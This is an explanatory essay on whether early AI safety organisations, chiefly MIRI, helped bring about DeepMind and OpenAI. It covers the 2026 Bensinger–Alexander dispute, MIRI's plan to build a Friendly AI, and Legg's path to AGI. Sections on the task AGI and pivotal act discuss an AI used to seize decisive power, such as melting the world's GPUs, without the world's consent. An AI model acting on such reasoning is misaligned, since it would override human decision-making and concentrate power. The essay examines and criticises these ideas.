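# Did early AI safety organisations help create DeepMind and OpenAI, and should they have managed their publicity better?

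## The accusation against the early AI safety organisations

Since the early 2000s, a few small organisations have warned that people could build a superintelligence, an AI that greatly surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that it could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The oldest of these organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015. Both laboratories aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. Some of their founders and early funders had read the warnings or knew the people who gave them. Critics conclude that the warnings helped create the laboratories, and that the organisations should have been more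 careful about what they said and to whom. Defenders answer that the story is mostly myth, that other people did most of the publicising, or that calculated messaging would have turned out no better.

### The exchange of April 2026

The accusation is old, and it came up again in April 2026 during an argument about something else. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI but posts his own views, had said that effective altruism's effect on the risk from AI was only about 55 per cent likely to be positive. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good, and many of them give money or their careers to AI safety. When someone asked what the bad part was, Bensinger answered in a post on X.

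Bensinger complained that effective altruists had supplied early money and staff to two of the leading AI companies, and that they had brought into the field a habit of working out how to spin their views instead of simply reporting them. His main targets were Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and a cluster of people around Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. He said these people played down their fears to avoid looking alarmist, hoping to gain influence they could use later. He thought the habit did general damage. A society finds out what is going on partly because experts blurt out what they think, and partly because most other speakers have simple motives, such as profit, that listeners can allow for. When specialists visibly trim their statements to suit a complicated plan, outsiders can't tell what they really believe.

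Bensinger later conceded that his description of the people he meant was "needlessly confusing and sloppy", and that many past and present Open Philanthropy staff held very reasonable views. He did not withdraw the charge of "caginess" and "soft-pedaling".

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that the charge was untrue. Amodei had said publicly that he saw a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably just pause AI development. Alexander thought the only remaining complaint was that Open Philanthropy chose its public words carefully, and that MIRI was badly placed to object to that. He argued that anyone who attacked such care should first admit that MIRI was directly responsible for the present situation, because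 it had introduced DeepMind to its funders, drawn Sam Altman and Elon Musk into AI, and built up excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley.

Alexander thought the damage came about because MIRI had told a number of rich and ambitious people that AI would be enormously powerful, which implied that whoever invested early would lead a race worth hundreds of billions of dollars. MIRI had also told them that the winner's machine would then destroy the world, but he argued that investors were always going to pay more attention to the power than to the destruction. In his view, a slightly more strategic MIRI would have asked in 2010 whether its publicity was likely to backfire.

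He wrote that he did not want to repeat this argument, which he and Bensinger had already had many times, but it started again anyway. Bensinger called the story a myth that spreads because it is funny, and others disputed both Alexander's history and his faith in strategy. In *AI #164*, an issue of his weekly newsletter from the middle of that month, Zvi Mowshowitz classed the dispute as "inside baseball" and thought most participants had not conducted themselves well. He added that the right amount of public argument over such questions is "very much not zero".

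By then the accusation had reached the press through reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares published in September 2025. Transformer's *Book Review* stated as fact that Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to their first major backer, and that the resulting investment helped launch the race he had spent years warning against. It also repeated Altman's remark that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, a review for *The Spectator*, was more guarded about DeepMind, writing that Yudkowsky "played a role" in the introduction. He also quoted Altman as saying that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Some people blamed the AI safety community as a whole. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Scott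 Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* set "counterfactuals and uncertainties aside" and held that the community had created the AGI race.

### The organisations, the laboratories and the people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, now called MIRI, says it first aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think that assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such an AI safe.

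Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to far more people than the Singularity Institute had reached. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit also founded in 2014, held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 where AI researchers met the people who had been warning about AI. The *Timeline of AI safety* marks 2014 as the year the subject gained more mainstream attention, including from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

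DeepMind had three founders: Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist who had designed computer games; Shane Legg, an AI researcher from New Zealand; and Mustafa Suleyman, a British entrepreneur. Transformer describes Legg as a longtime devotee of Yudkowsky. Its first major backer was Peter Thiel, an American investor who had co-founded the payments company PayPal and also gave money to the Singularity Institute. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

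OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its best-known founders were Altman and Musk. Altman then ran the startup investor Y Combinator and later became OpenAI's chief executive, while Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. In 2021 several senior staff, including Amodei, left OpenAI to found Anthropic. The accusation therefore involves Anthropic only indirectly, although Anthropic was the main subject of Bensinger's original complaint.

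### Four separate claims

Alexander's accusation is short, but it contains four claims, and each of them could be true or false whatever the answer to the others:

1. The warnings contributed to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI.
2. DeepMind and OpenAI brought advanced AI forward.
3. The organisations that gave the warnings could have foreseen this.
4. A better public strategy was available to them.

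A warning can contribute to the founding of a laboratory in several ways. It can give a future founder the idea that AGI is possible and important. It can attract a circle of people through which a founder meets an investor. It can frighten someone into starting a rival laboratory so that the existing one does not reach AGI alone. It can also work as hype, meaning publicity that raises expectations of how powerful AI will be, whether or not it also warns of danger. A lecture predicting that superintelligence will arrive within decades and kill everyone is hype in this sense, even if the lecturer's only aim is to prevent that. These routes need separate treatment, partly because they trace back to different people. Alexander held MIRI responsible for everything, but Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* and FLI organised the Puerto Rico conference.

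An act can also contribute to an outcome without making a difference to it. The counterfactual effect of an act is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose an acquaintance introduces a founder to an investor, and the founder would otherwise have found the same money elsewhere three months later. The introduction contributed to the company, but its counterfactual effect was to save three months. Bensinger used this idea in the post that started the quarrel. He wrote that he is normally a little sceptical about blaming people who made the AI race worse, since somebody else might have done the same, but that this excuse fits effective altruists less well because their combination of traits and views is so unusual. Much the same could be said of the Singularity Institute in 2010, so the excuse needs equal scrutiny whichever group it is used to defend.

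Judging whether the laboratories brought advanced AI forward requires a comparison with a world in which Google, other technology companies and the universities carried on without DeepMind or OpenAI. Even a clear answer would not settle how much harm the lost time did. In the same reply Alexander argued that a couple of extra years, gained by keeping safety-minded people out of the laboratories, would have been worth nothing. In his view, the outcome depends on how aware the world is of the danger when it arrives, and he expected that awareness to be delayed by as much as the danger. Anyone who accepts his argument also has to accept that bringing AI forward by a few years did little damage, and has to base the complaint against MIRI on something else, such as who ended up in charge of the technology.

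The organisations' foresight has to be judged by what people knew at the time. In 2010 few investors took AGI seriously, and nobody could have known which research programme would succeed or which listener would run a leading laboratory. But Alexander's point requires only that someone should have predicted how investors would react to a story about unlimited power with a warning attached. A fair judgement would require finding out whether anyone made that prediction before the laboratories existed, and what the organisations expected their publicity to do.

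The claim that the organisations should have had a better strategy needs a specific alternative. Strategic communication means choosing what to say, and to whom, by its predicted effect on the audience, while plain statement means saying what one believes about the risk without shaping it for effect. The organisations might have stayed silent, spoken only to researchers, or talked about the danger of AGI while saying less about its power. Each option would have had drawbacks, since the same publicity also recruited people to work on safety. Quite possibly, the harm was foreseeable and no better course existed. One commenter on Richard Ngo's essay *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* took roughly this position, writing that drawing attention to the importance of AGI "will inevitably cause some of them to race towards ...". If so, it is not clear that anyone made a mistake.

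One has to accept all four claims to blame the organisations as Alexander did, but not to draw a lesson about how to talk about AI today. That lesson holds if the warnings sped up the building of AGI and a different approach would have avoided this, even if nobody could have foreseen it in 2010.

### Why the dispute continues

The argument continues partly because the two sides dispute who is entitled to criticise whom. Alexander said that Bensinger's criticism of Open Philanthropy should start with a confession about MIRI's own history, though he did not say that this history made the criticism false. Bensinger answered that a reader could think "MIRI is terrible in every way" and still conclude that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the discussion forum LessWrong, pointed out that Alexander had himself been writing about AI at about the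 same time as MIRI, so any blame would fall on him too. One side accuses MIRI of helping to create DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other accuses the effective altruists of helping to create OpenAI and Anthropic. The two sides also share many donors and recruits, who have to decide whose judgement to trust, and the record of the past fifteen years is the obvious evidence for them to use.

Ngo, who worked on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI before leaving to work independently, has pressed for this kind of examination. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI at the three leading companies while believing that they were making it safer. Ngo wants individuals to demand honest public conversations about what happened, and to be guided by people's willingness to have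 those conversations when choosing whom to work for, fund and associate with. Later that year Paul Christiano, one of the most influential of those researchers, joined OpenAI's board. Ngo objected that ties to the company had led safety researchers, himself included, to keep quiet about its conduct, and said he could not find any critical comment about OpenAI from Christiano's earlier years there. His charge is about researchers' work inside the companies, not the earlier public warnings, but both raise the question of whether people who set out to reduce a danger ended up increasing it.

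The other, practical reason is that the organisations are still giving warnings, now to much larger audiences. Since 2023 MIRI has put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it regards candour as a good default. Other advocates prefer a moderate tone that preserves their access to government, industry and the universities. In his review (Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, 2025) of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Alexander observed that each camp honestly believes its position, does not want to adjust it for the sake of publicity, and happens to think that its own message is also the better publicity.

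If the early warnings drew in the people who built the laboratories, warning governments might lead them to build AI too. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes a passage from Ngo's retrospective of AI alignment that lists trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously among current strategies that seem likely to repeat earlier mistakes. A commenter on the retrospective asked whether people who fear superintelligence should stop discussing it in public altogether and dismiss it as hype, in the hope of bursting the investment bubble. The commenter thought not, but did not know how far such caution should go and asked for principled or historically tested ways to decide.

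## What the Singularity Institute said, did and planned

### An attempt to build superintelligence, 2000 to 2010

Yudkowsky was twenty when he and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. He had been writing about superhuman AI since he was seventeen, much of it for mailing lists on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The Singularity in the Institute's name is the point at which minds smarter than ours appear and begin to drive technological progress. On its tax forms from 2000 to 2006, the Institute stated that its main purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on the public Timelines wiki.

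Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky gradually gave up his belief that greater intelligence brings greater morality. His *Creating Friendly AI* (June 2001) already treated good behaviour as a design problem, and set out over nearly 280 pages how to build an AI that would stay benevolent while it rewrote its own code. The paper's front matter carried praise from Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, so the Institute's early readers included at least one person trying to build AGI.

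Yudkowsky's change of mind altered the design of the AI but not the plan to build it. A month after *Creating Friendly AI* came out, the Institute began developing Flare, a programming language to help create a superhuman AI. It cancelled Flare in 2003. That April Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers". In 2004 he proposed a goal for the eventual AI, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI should do roughly what humanity would want if people were better informed, more intelligent and more consistent. Writers on the subject call this type of AI a sovereign because it would shape the whole future on its own judgement, without waiting for instructions.

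For a few years the Institute also supported other people's attempts to build AGI. In 2007 it changed the purpose on its tax forms to developing safe, self-modifying AGI and fostering a research community around AGI, and it made Goertzel its director of research. In 2008 it gave a grant to start OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project. Google's programme for student programmers paid eleven interns to work on it that summer. The Institute then lost interest in OpenCog, and according to Timelines, Goertzel stepped down in 2010. OpenCog never became a rival to DeepMind or OpenAI, but funding an AGI project contributes more directly to AGI than any lecture does. Alexander does not mention the grant in his accusation.

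### The Singularity Summits

The Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That winter Peter Thiel offered to match donations up to $100,000, and he joined its board of advisers in February 2006. On 13 May 2006 the Institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University. It ran one every year until 2012, usually in the Bay Area but in New York in 2009 and 2011. DeepMind's founders approached Thiel at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco.

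The Summits were meant to bring in publicity and money. In its 2011 strategic plan, the Singularity Institute described the conference as a growing source of funding and said that its past prestigious speakers made it easier to recruit more. The speakers it named included Ray Kurzweil, an inventor famous for optimistic predictions about superhuman AI, Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica. The Institute also noted that a few speakers, such as the philosopher David Chalmers, had gone on to write about its concerns.

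This list matters to the charge of hype because someone who bought a ticket to hear Kurzweil and Wolfram would have come away with a higher opinion of what AI might do, and perhaps with no greater fear of it. Even supporters noticed that the event did not suit the Institute. One of them, Joshua Fox, welcomed the Summit's sale in December 2012 to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley training company with an optimistic view of new technology. He said the event had "always been off-topic" in substance for the Institute and suited the buyer better. But Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director from 2011 to 2015, wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that it would have gone on running the conference if Singularity University had not made an offer.

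### The essays and the fan fiction

In the early years, Yudkowsky argued directly for the importance of making superintelligence safe, and the people who responded were mostly people who liked reading about future technology. Muehlhauser recalled that when Yudkowsky put basic arguments to them, such as that a very intelligent machine could have any goal at all, including a worthless one, their replies resembled free association. Yudkowsky concluded that he needed readers who reasoned carefully, and that he would have to attract them by writing about something other than AI.

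He had mentioned the idea in 2003, when he told the same mailing list that he hoped to write a book on rationality that would bring in the programmers he wanted. The book turned into several hundred blog posts, known as the Sequences, which he began on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias and finished in April 2009. AI is one of many subjects in them, along with probability, common errors of judgement and the philosophy of mind. In February 2009 he used them to start LessWrong, which the Institute openly called a key venue for recruitment. Many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the Institute there.

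From February 2010 to March 2015, Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. The Institute paid his salary while he took time off from other work to write it. When Muehlhauser saw someone do something useful for the Institute for the first time, such as giving money or doing research, he tried to trace how they had found it. By the end of 2013, the most common first contact was the Harry Potter story, followed by the Sequences.

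So the Institute did practise a sort of strategic communication. Yudkowsky chose subjects that he thought would attract useful recruits, and checked his choices against experience. But he could not stop a founder or an investor from reading the same material.

### How many people the Institute reached

MIRI (2013), explaining its new strategy in April of that year, said that its outreach, and the Summits in particular, had brought its mission to "thousands of people". The detailed figures come from Muehlhauser's review of 2013, and they describe a small audience:

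| Channel | Period | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Main website, old address | July 2012 to February 2013 | 14,843 visitors a month |
| Main website, new address | from March 2013 | 28,613 visitors a month |
| Friendly-AI.com, an introductory site | 2013 | 50 visitors a month |
| Newsletter | December 2013 | 10,024 subscribers |
| Six general talks at universities, companies and a conference | 2013 | about 195 people in all |
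| Ebook *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* | April to November 2013 | 1,379 sales |
| Free paperbacks of the opening chapters of the Harry Potter story | 2013 | more than 2,500 copies |

These numbers are from the year after the last Summit that the Institute ran alone, three years after DeepMind started. The Institute was deliberately doing less that year, so the numbers understate its reach at its peak, but they still give a sense of scale. About 20 people came to one of the talks, at Facebook. MIRI invited several major journalists to two events in the Bay Area, but no major story followed. Most of the people who attended were already close friends of the organisation.

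The Singularity Institute's 2006 fundraiser, which Thiel matched, had a target of $100,000 in donations. Its fundraiser at the end of 2010 had a target of $125,000, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, put up the matching money. In 2009 two former employees stole $118,803 from the Institute, about as much as one of these fundraisers sought from donors.

The figures show that the Institute's audience was too small for it to have made superintelligence a popular subject itself. But it had Thiel among its advisers in 2006 and did not need a mass readership to influence Silicon Valley. If it influenced the founding of the laboratories, it did so through particular readers and acquaintances.

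### The plan to build a Friendly AI

This recruiting was meant to lead to a Friendly AI. In a video that appeared online in 2011, Yudkowsky described his job as working out how to build one and then building it. He said the Institute had other concerns, such as getting more people to pay attention to the problem, but its core reasoning was: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." According to notes of a February 2011 conversation with the Institute's staff, published by Open Philanthropy (2011), Yudkowsky was planning to attend a conference on AGI at Google that year, hoping to make the connections he would need to assemble a Friendly AI team later.

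The Institute's plan had few details, and in 2010 it had no written strategy. Muehlhauser joined as an intern in April 2011, when the Institute was eleven years old and DeepMind had existed for a year. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he told supporters that one of his first projects was to spend over a hundred hours with his colleagues writing the Institute's first strategic plan. The lack of an earlier one makes it less likely that the Institute weighed up the effects of its publicity in 2010 and misjudged them.

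Muehlhauser was less sure than Yudkowsky that the Institute should build Friendly AI itself. In a footnote to MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), he wrote that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or some equivalent organisation, creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser hoped this would not be necessary, and added that few people thought a nonprofit research organisation had much chance of being first. When the two men revised the bylaws early that year, they agreed as a compromise that MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals".

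In October 2013, Yudkowsky discussed MIRI's strategy with Holden Karnofsky and two of Karnofsky's advisers, including Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic. According to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". He said he had never had much hope of approaching another AGI project at the last moment with results that would make its system safe. The successful project would have to work with a high level of concern from the start. It did not necessarily have to be "in MIRI's basement", he said, but he thought no existing AI project came close to that standard.

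### The turn to research, and then to secrecy

By then the Institute had changed its name and most of its activities. It had already sold the Summit when it became MIRI in January 2013, and its courses on rationality went to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. That left research, mostly in mathematics, on questions such as how an AI that reasons by formal proof could trust a modified version of itself. MIRI chose mathematics partly because academics would engage with it whether or not they shared MIRI's worries. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it online. The research effort was tiny, with four people at the first workshop, in November 2012, and twelve at the second. In the research part of the organisation's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI had published about as much work on Friendly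 AI that year as in all previous years combined.

MIRI also cut back its publicity, because more outreach might not achieve much and because FHI at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge could do it with more prestige. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) went further, leaving most public outreach to those two centres, FLI, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. MIRI was therefore withdrawing from publicity in the two years before OpenAI began, and the public concern of 2014 and 2015 was largely other people's work. MIRI still expected to help promote Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and it planned to publish something when the film *Transcendence* came out because so many people would be looking.

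Neither the strategy post nor the outreach review mentions that publicity could make AGI arrive sooner. Muehlhauser remarked in 2013 that speeding up development in general might increase the risk of catastrophe, but he did not apply this idea to the Summits or the essays. MIRI cut back on publicity because it thought the work was a poor use of its staff, and it kept the kinds that worked.

MIRI's clearest precaution against shortening timelines was a policy, announced in November 2018, of keeping most of its new results internal unless someone made an explicit decision to release them. One reason was that a better understanding of how to make AI safe might also help people make it more powerful. MIRI also wanted its researchers to think freely without worrying about misuse, and to spend their time making progress instead of explaining it to outsiders. The policy covered a programme, begun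 in 2017, that looked for an entirely new way of building AI whose reasoning people could inspect. Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* repeats Nate Soares's verdict from December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed". MIRI has since turned to public campaigning. The secrecy policy came eight years after DeepMind's founding and three years after OpenAI's, and it did not cover public statements by MIRI's staff about how powerful AI would become.

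### Wei Dai's case against the plan

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, had argued with the Institute about its plan since 2004. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a LessWrong post, Wei Dai (2025) contends that the plan would have been a bad one even if the technical problem had been easy. MIRI gave up on building Friendly AI because the problem turned out to be harder than it had hoped. Its defenders can say that nobody could have known this in advance, but that would not answer his objection.

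His first objection is that Yudkowsky would have had to build his own answers to disputed philosophical questions into the machine, above all about what makes anything good, and the AI would have acted on them even if most professional philosophers rejected them. Another is that a small team could easily overlook a problem that nobody had yet thought of, so it could never justify the confidence it would need to switch the system on. The plan was pointless if the team was careful enough to see this and never launched, and reckless if it launched anyway. In the comments, Wei Dai compared the position with cryptography, where researchers have published proofs that a system was secure and others have broken it years later because the proof rested on a false assumption. Cryptographers at least publish their work for rivals to attack, which a team that needed speed and secrecy could not do.

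He also objected that success would have given a handful of people the ability to remake or destroy the world, and that most of the world would have refused permission if anyone had asked. His last and most relevant objection was that the plan "predictably inspired others (such as DeepMind and OpenAI) to join the race" and made it harder for people who wanted to pause or stop AI to get attention and money.

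Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, offered a defence that he described as three-quarters his honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. He agreed that the plan was very bad, but thought its supporters had always known that and had considered the alternatives worse. He argued that somebody was going to build superintelligence, and that whoever did would also improvise their philosophy, miss hidden problems and end up with enormous power. Wei Dai's alternative was to delay AI and meanwhile use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses to work on the problem. Byrnes replied that existing geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so having more of them would probably lead to the same outcome sooner.

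### Did MIRI mean to do it itself?

Wei Dai originally wrote that MIRI planned to build a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka disputed this. He said he had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and that throughout, the plan had seemed to be to make progress on alignment, build up a public field of research that could help, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the important decisions. He made an exception for the years of confidential research, which he understood less well. Wei Dai changed the wording to "world-altering Friendly AI".

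Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who posts as jessicata, thought Habryka's account was incomplete and pointed to two ideas that Yudkowsky had developed on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. The first was a task AGI, a very powerful AI that carries out limited jobs its operators give it, unlike a sovereign, which would decide for itself what is best for everyone. Yudkowsky created the page on task AGI in June 2015. The operators would use it to perform the second, a pivotal act, which is a single intervention large enough to remove the danger that someone else would build a hostile superintelligence. The examples on Arbital included copying human minds into computers and running them at high speed to solve the remaining problems, and directly preventing any hostile superintelligence from being created.

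The reasoning is that making an AI that can safely run the entire future is extremely hard, because its makers must get every value right, while making one that can safely do one big job is less hard. But one safe AI does not protect anyone if a careless group can switch on an unsafe one a year later, so the job has to stop that group. As an illustration, people at MIRI discussed melting all the world's graphics processors, the chips that AI runs on. When Taylor suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, she was told that the job had to be much bigger. Wei Dai doubts that any such job exists. He argued that if somebody destroyed the processors, everyone would start building new ones the next day and the race would begin again.

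Taylor argued that whoever performed a pivotal act would hold an extraordinary concentration of power, and that the article on task AGI acknowledged this by warning that such a system would keep tempting its users for as long as they had it. Habryka accepted that MIRI had discussed the power involved, but he saw a "huge enormous gulf" between planning to perform a pivotal act and publishing advice for whoever ends up with the technology, ideally someone with as much legitimacy as possible. Taylor argued that MIRI had encouraged pivotal acts in general, and that its secrecy made it hard for outsiders to tell what role it expected to play. She did not claim to know that MIRI meant to perform one itself.

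The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they describe different periods. Wei Dai was writing about a debate that took place more than twelve years earlier, and Habryka's knowledge of MIRI goes back about ten years. The evidence for the early period is strong. The tax forms, the 2011 video, the plan to recruit a team and Muehlhauser's footnote all show that the Institute, or at least Yudkowsky, intended to build a Friendly AI. After rereading the old discussions, Habryka conceded that there had been a real debate, in which a number of people argued for simply building it. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky wrote at the time that he was not confident this was easier or safer than enhancing human intelligence, and that he might change jobs if a better method turned up. The evidence is weaker from 2013 on. The bylaws made building a last resort, and it is unclear from the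 task AGI articles who was supposed to do the building. Wei Dai suspects that MIRI's members had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was the most influential and the most eager to take part personally.

DeepMind began in 2010, when the plan was still in force, so no one can dismiss Wei Dai's charge that the plan inspired competitors by saying there was no plan.

### Did the plan start a race?

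More importantly, Byrnes distinguished the Institute's attempt to build Friendly AI from its efforts to publicise superintelligence by giving talks, building a community and introducing people to one another. The Institute could have worked on Friendly AI in secret without introducing anyone to investors, or held the same Summits without intending to build anything.

Wei Dai's evidence for his charge is all about publicity. In a footnote, he cites reports that Shane Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky, and that Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel. Byrnes replied that neither event has anything to do with the plan to build. Yudkowsky did not yet believe in the danger when he gave the talk, so it was not a warning.

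The plan could have started a race only if a founder believed the Institute might succeed. Byrnes would be surprised if Demis Hassabis had founded DeepMind partly to build AGI before MIRI did. He guessed that Hassabis did not expect MIRI to build anything powerful and saw it as a safety organisation whose work would not help make AI more capable. His evidence was that DeepMind pursued a very different line of research. Byrnes was not around at the time, but the Institute's limited means in 2010 support his guess. It raised money in appeals of around $100,000 and had published little technical work, and its director later admitted that few people gave an organisation of its kind much chance of being first. In the October 2013 discussion Muehlhauser said that the quickest way to AGI was probably some "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", the opposite of what MIRI was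 trying to design, so a competitor who agreed with him had no reason to hurry because of MIRI.

Wei Dai's word "predictably" is also hard to support from his own record. In the 2004 objection he quotes, he advised the Institute to put more resources into "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and to look at other routes, such as enhancing human intelligence. He did not warn that rivals would join in. Byrnes pointed out that the objection, if anything, recommends more of the activity that Byrnes thinks did the damage.

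Byrnes's reply does not address a weaker version of the charge. The Institute told its readers that someone was going to build superintelligence, so careful people had better do it first. A founder could accept that argument without seeing the Institute as a competitor, and could decide that he was the careful person to do it. The Institute's plan would then have spread as an example to follow. Only the founders' own accounts of their motives could confirm this.

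Wei Dai also objected that the plan crowded out people who wanted to slow AI down. He remembers a document by Justin Shovelain, circulated around 2011, which argued for enhancing human intelligence before attempting AI. It seemed to be gaining support, but nothing came of it. He suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about building Friendly AI contributed to this, since many people deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy, but says he has no direct evidence. Another participant in the thread suggested a simpler explanation, that people had not funded such work because they wrongly assumed MIRI was already doing it.

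Byrnes was much less reassuring about the publicity. He thought that, on the face of it, there was a strong case that publicising superintelligence had sped up its development, which Bensinger denies. The publicity also helped create the field of alignment research, and Byrnes did not know how to weigh one effect against the other. He still leaned towards approving of it, because he thought people whose lives are at risk should by default be told.

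## How DeepMind's founders found the idea and the money

Wei Dai bases his charge on two reports, that Shane Legg got the idea of AGI from Yudkowsky's talk in 2000 and that Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis to Peter Thiel ten years later. Some steps in this history are supported by a record from the time or by several independent accounts. Others rest on one party's word, and a few are inferences that nobody involved has confirmed.

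### Shane Legg's route to AGI

Legg was studying general theories of learning before the Institute existed. He wrote his master's thesis at the University of Auckland in 1996, and an old version of Wikipedia's article *Shane Legg* gives the thesis's title as *Solomonoff Induction*. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical description of ideal prediction. The ideal predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and bases its forecast on the weighted total. No real computer can do this, but the theory defines exactly what it would mean for a machine to learn anything learnable. So Legg knew the theory four years before Yudkowsky's talk, but the thesis doesn't show that he already wanted to build a thinking machine.

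Legg's first job was as a database programmer. He told Despres in *Interview with Shane Legg* that he did it for two and a half years and found regular office work "totally and absolutely not for me". He later worked at Webmind for Ben Goertzel, who wanted to build AGI. Anybody there would have heard the case for AGI from Goertzel, even without Yudkowsky. It is unclear whether Legg took the job before or after the talk. Goertzel knew Yudkowsky's work well enough to praise it in print in 2001, so Legg may well have come across both men through the same circle.

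Legg himself traces his beliefs about AGI to Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he first formed them in about 2001, after reading the book. Another podcast, Cognitive Revolution, rebroadcast the interview as *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*. The book convinced him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. Cheap computing and plentiful data would make it increasingly rewarding to find algorithms that could use them, so people would probably find some. Legg then worked out that in the 2020s it should be possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he thought this would eventually lead to AGI.

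He told TIME the same story in 2023, and added that he had taken his forecast seriously enough to go back to university. The forecast changed little over the years. In 2009 he wrote on his blog that human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, and that his mean estimate was 2028. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong he gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028.

Legg did not mention Yudkowsky in either account. That is only weak evidence against the reported claim that the talk introduced him to AGI, because Patel had asked him how he arrived at his dates, not where he first heard of the idea. He could have met the idea in Yudkowsky's talk and been convinced of it a year later by Kurzweil's book. His interviews therefore neither confirm nor contradict that claim. The stronger claim, that the talk changed the direction of his life, fits his account badly, because he says he returned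 to university after drawing a forecast from Kurzweil that persuaded him to do so. Kurzweil published the book in 1999, a year before the Institute began.

In 2003 Legg began a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, who had combined Solomonoff's ideal predictor with a rule for making decisions. The resulting theoretical agent, AIXI, predicts the consequences of every possible course of action and takes the one with the highest expected reward. *Machine Super Intelligence* (USI, 2008), the university's notice of Legg's thesis defence on 17 June, describes the thesis as an exploration of AIXI. In the thesis, Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. He told Patel that the large AI models of the 2020s bore the theory out, since they are very good predictors that engineers can turn into agents by adding search and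 rewards. These ideas came from academic research, and Legg later recruited Hutter to DeepMind.

At the end of Legg's doctorate, the Institute's Canadian branch reportedly gave him a $10,000 prize for his thesis. Wikipedia's article *Shane Legg* once stated this as fact, but a later version attributes the claim only to the introduction to an email interview on a self-published blog. TIME reports that the thesis won "a notable prize" but does not say who awarded it. The prize is probably real, but it cannot have drawn Legg to the subject, because he had already spent five years on it by then.

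Transformer's description of Legg as a longtime devotee of Yudkowsky is hard to reconcile with what Legg told Despres shortly after his doctorate. Asked which values he shared with the extropians, a transhumanist group whose circles Yudkowsky had come from, Legg answered that he didn't know much about them. He was also unsure about a "singularity", though he expected things to "get really crazy" at some point after human-level AGI. He wanted to invent a powerful AGI and have it make the world a much better place. He also wanted to contribute to AI safety, but thought the problem was so tricky that he didn't expect to achieve much.

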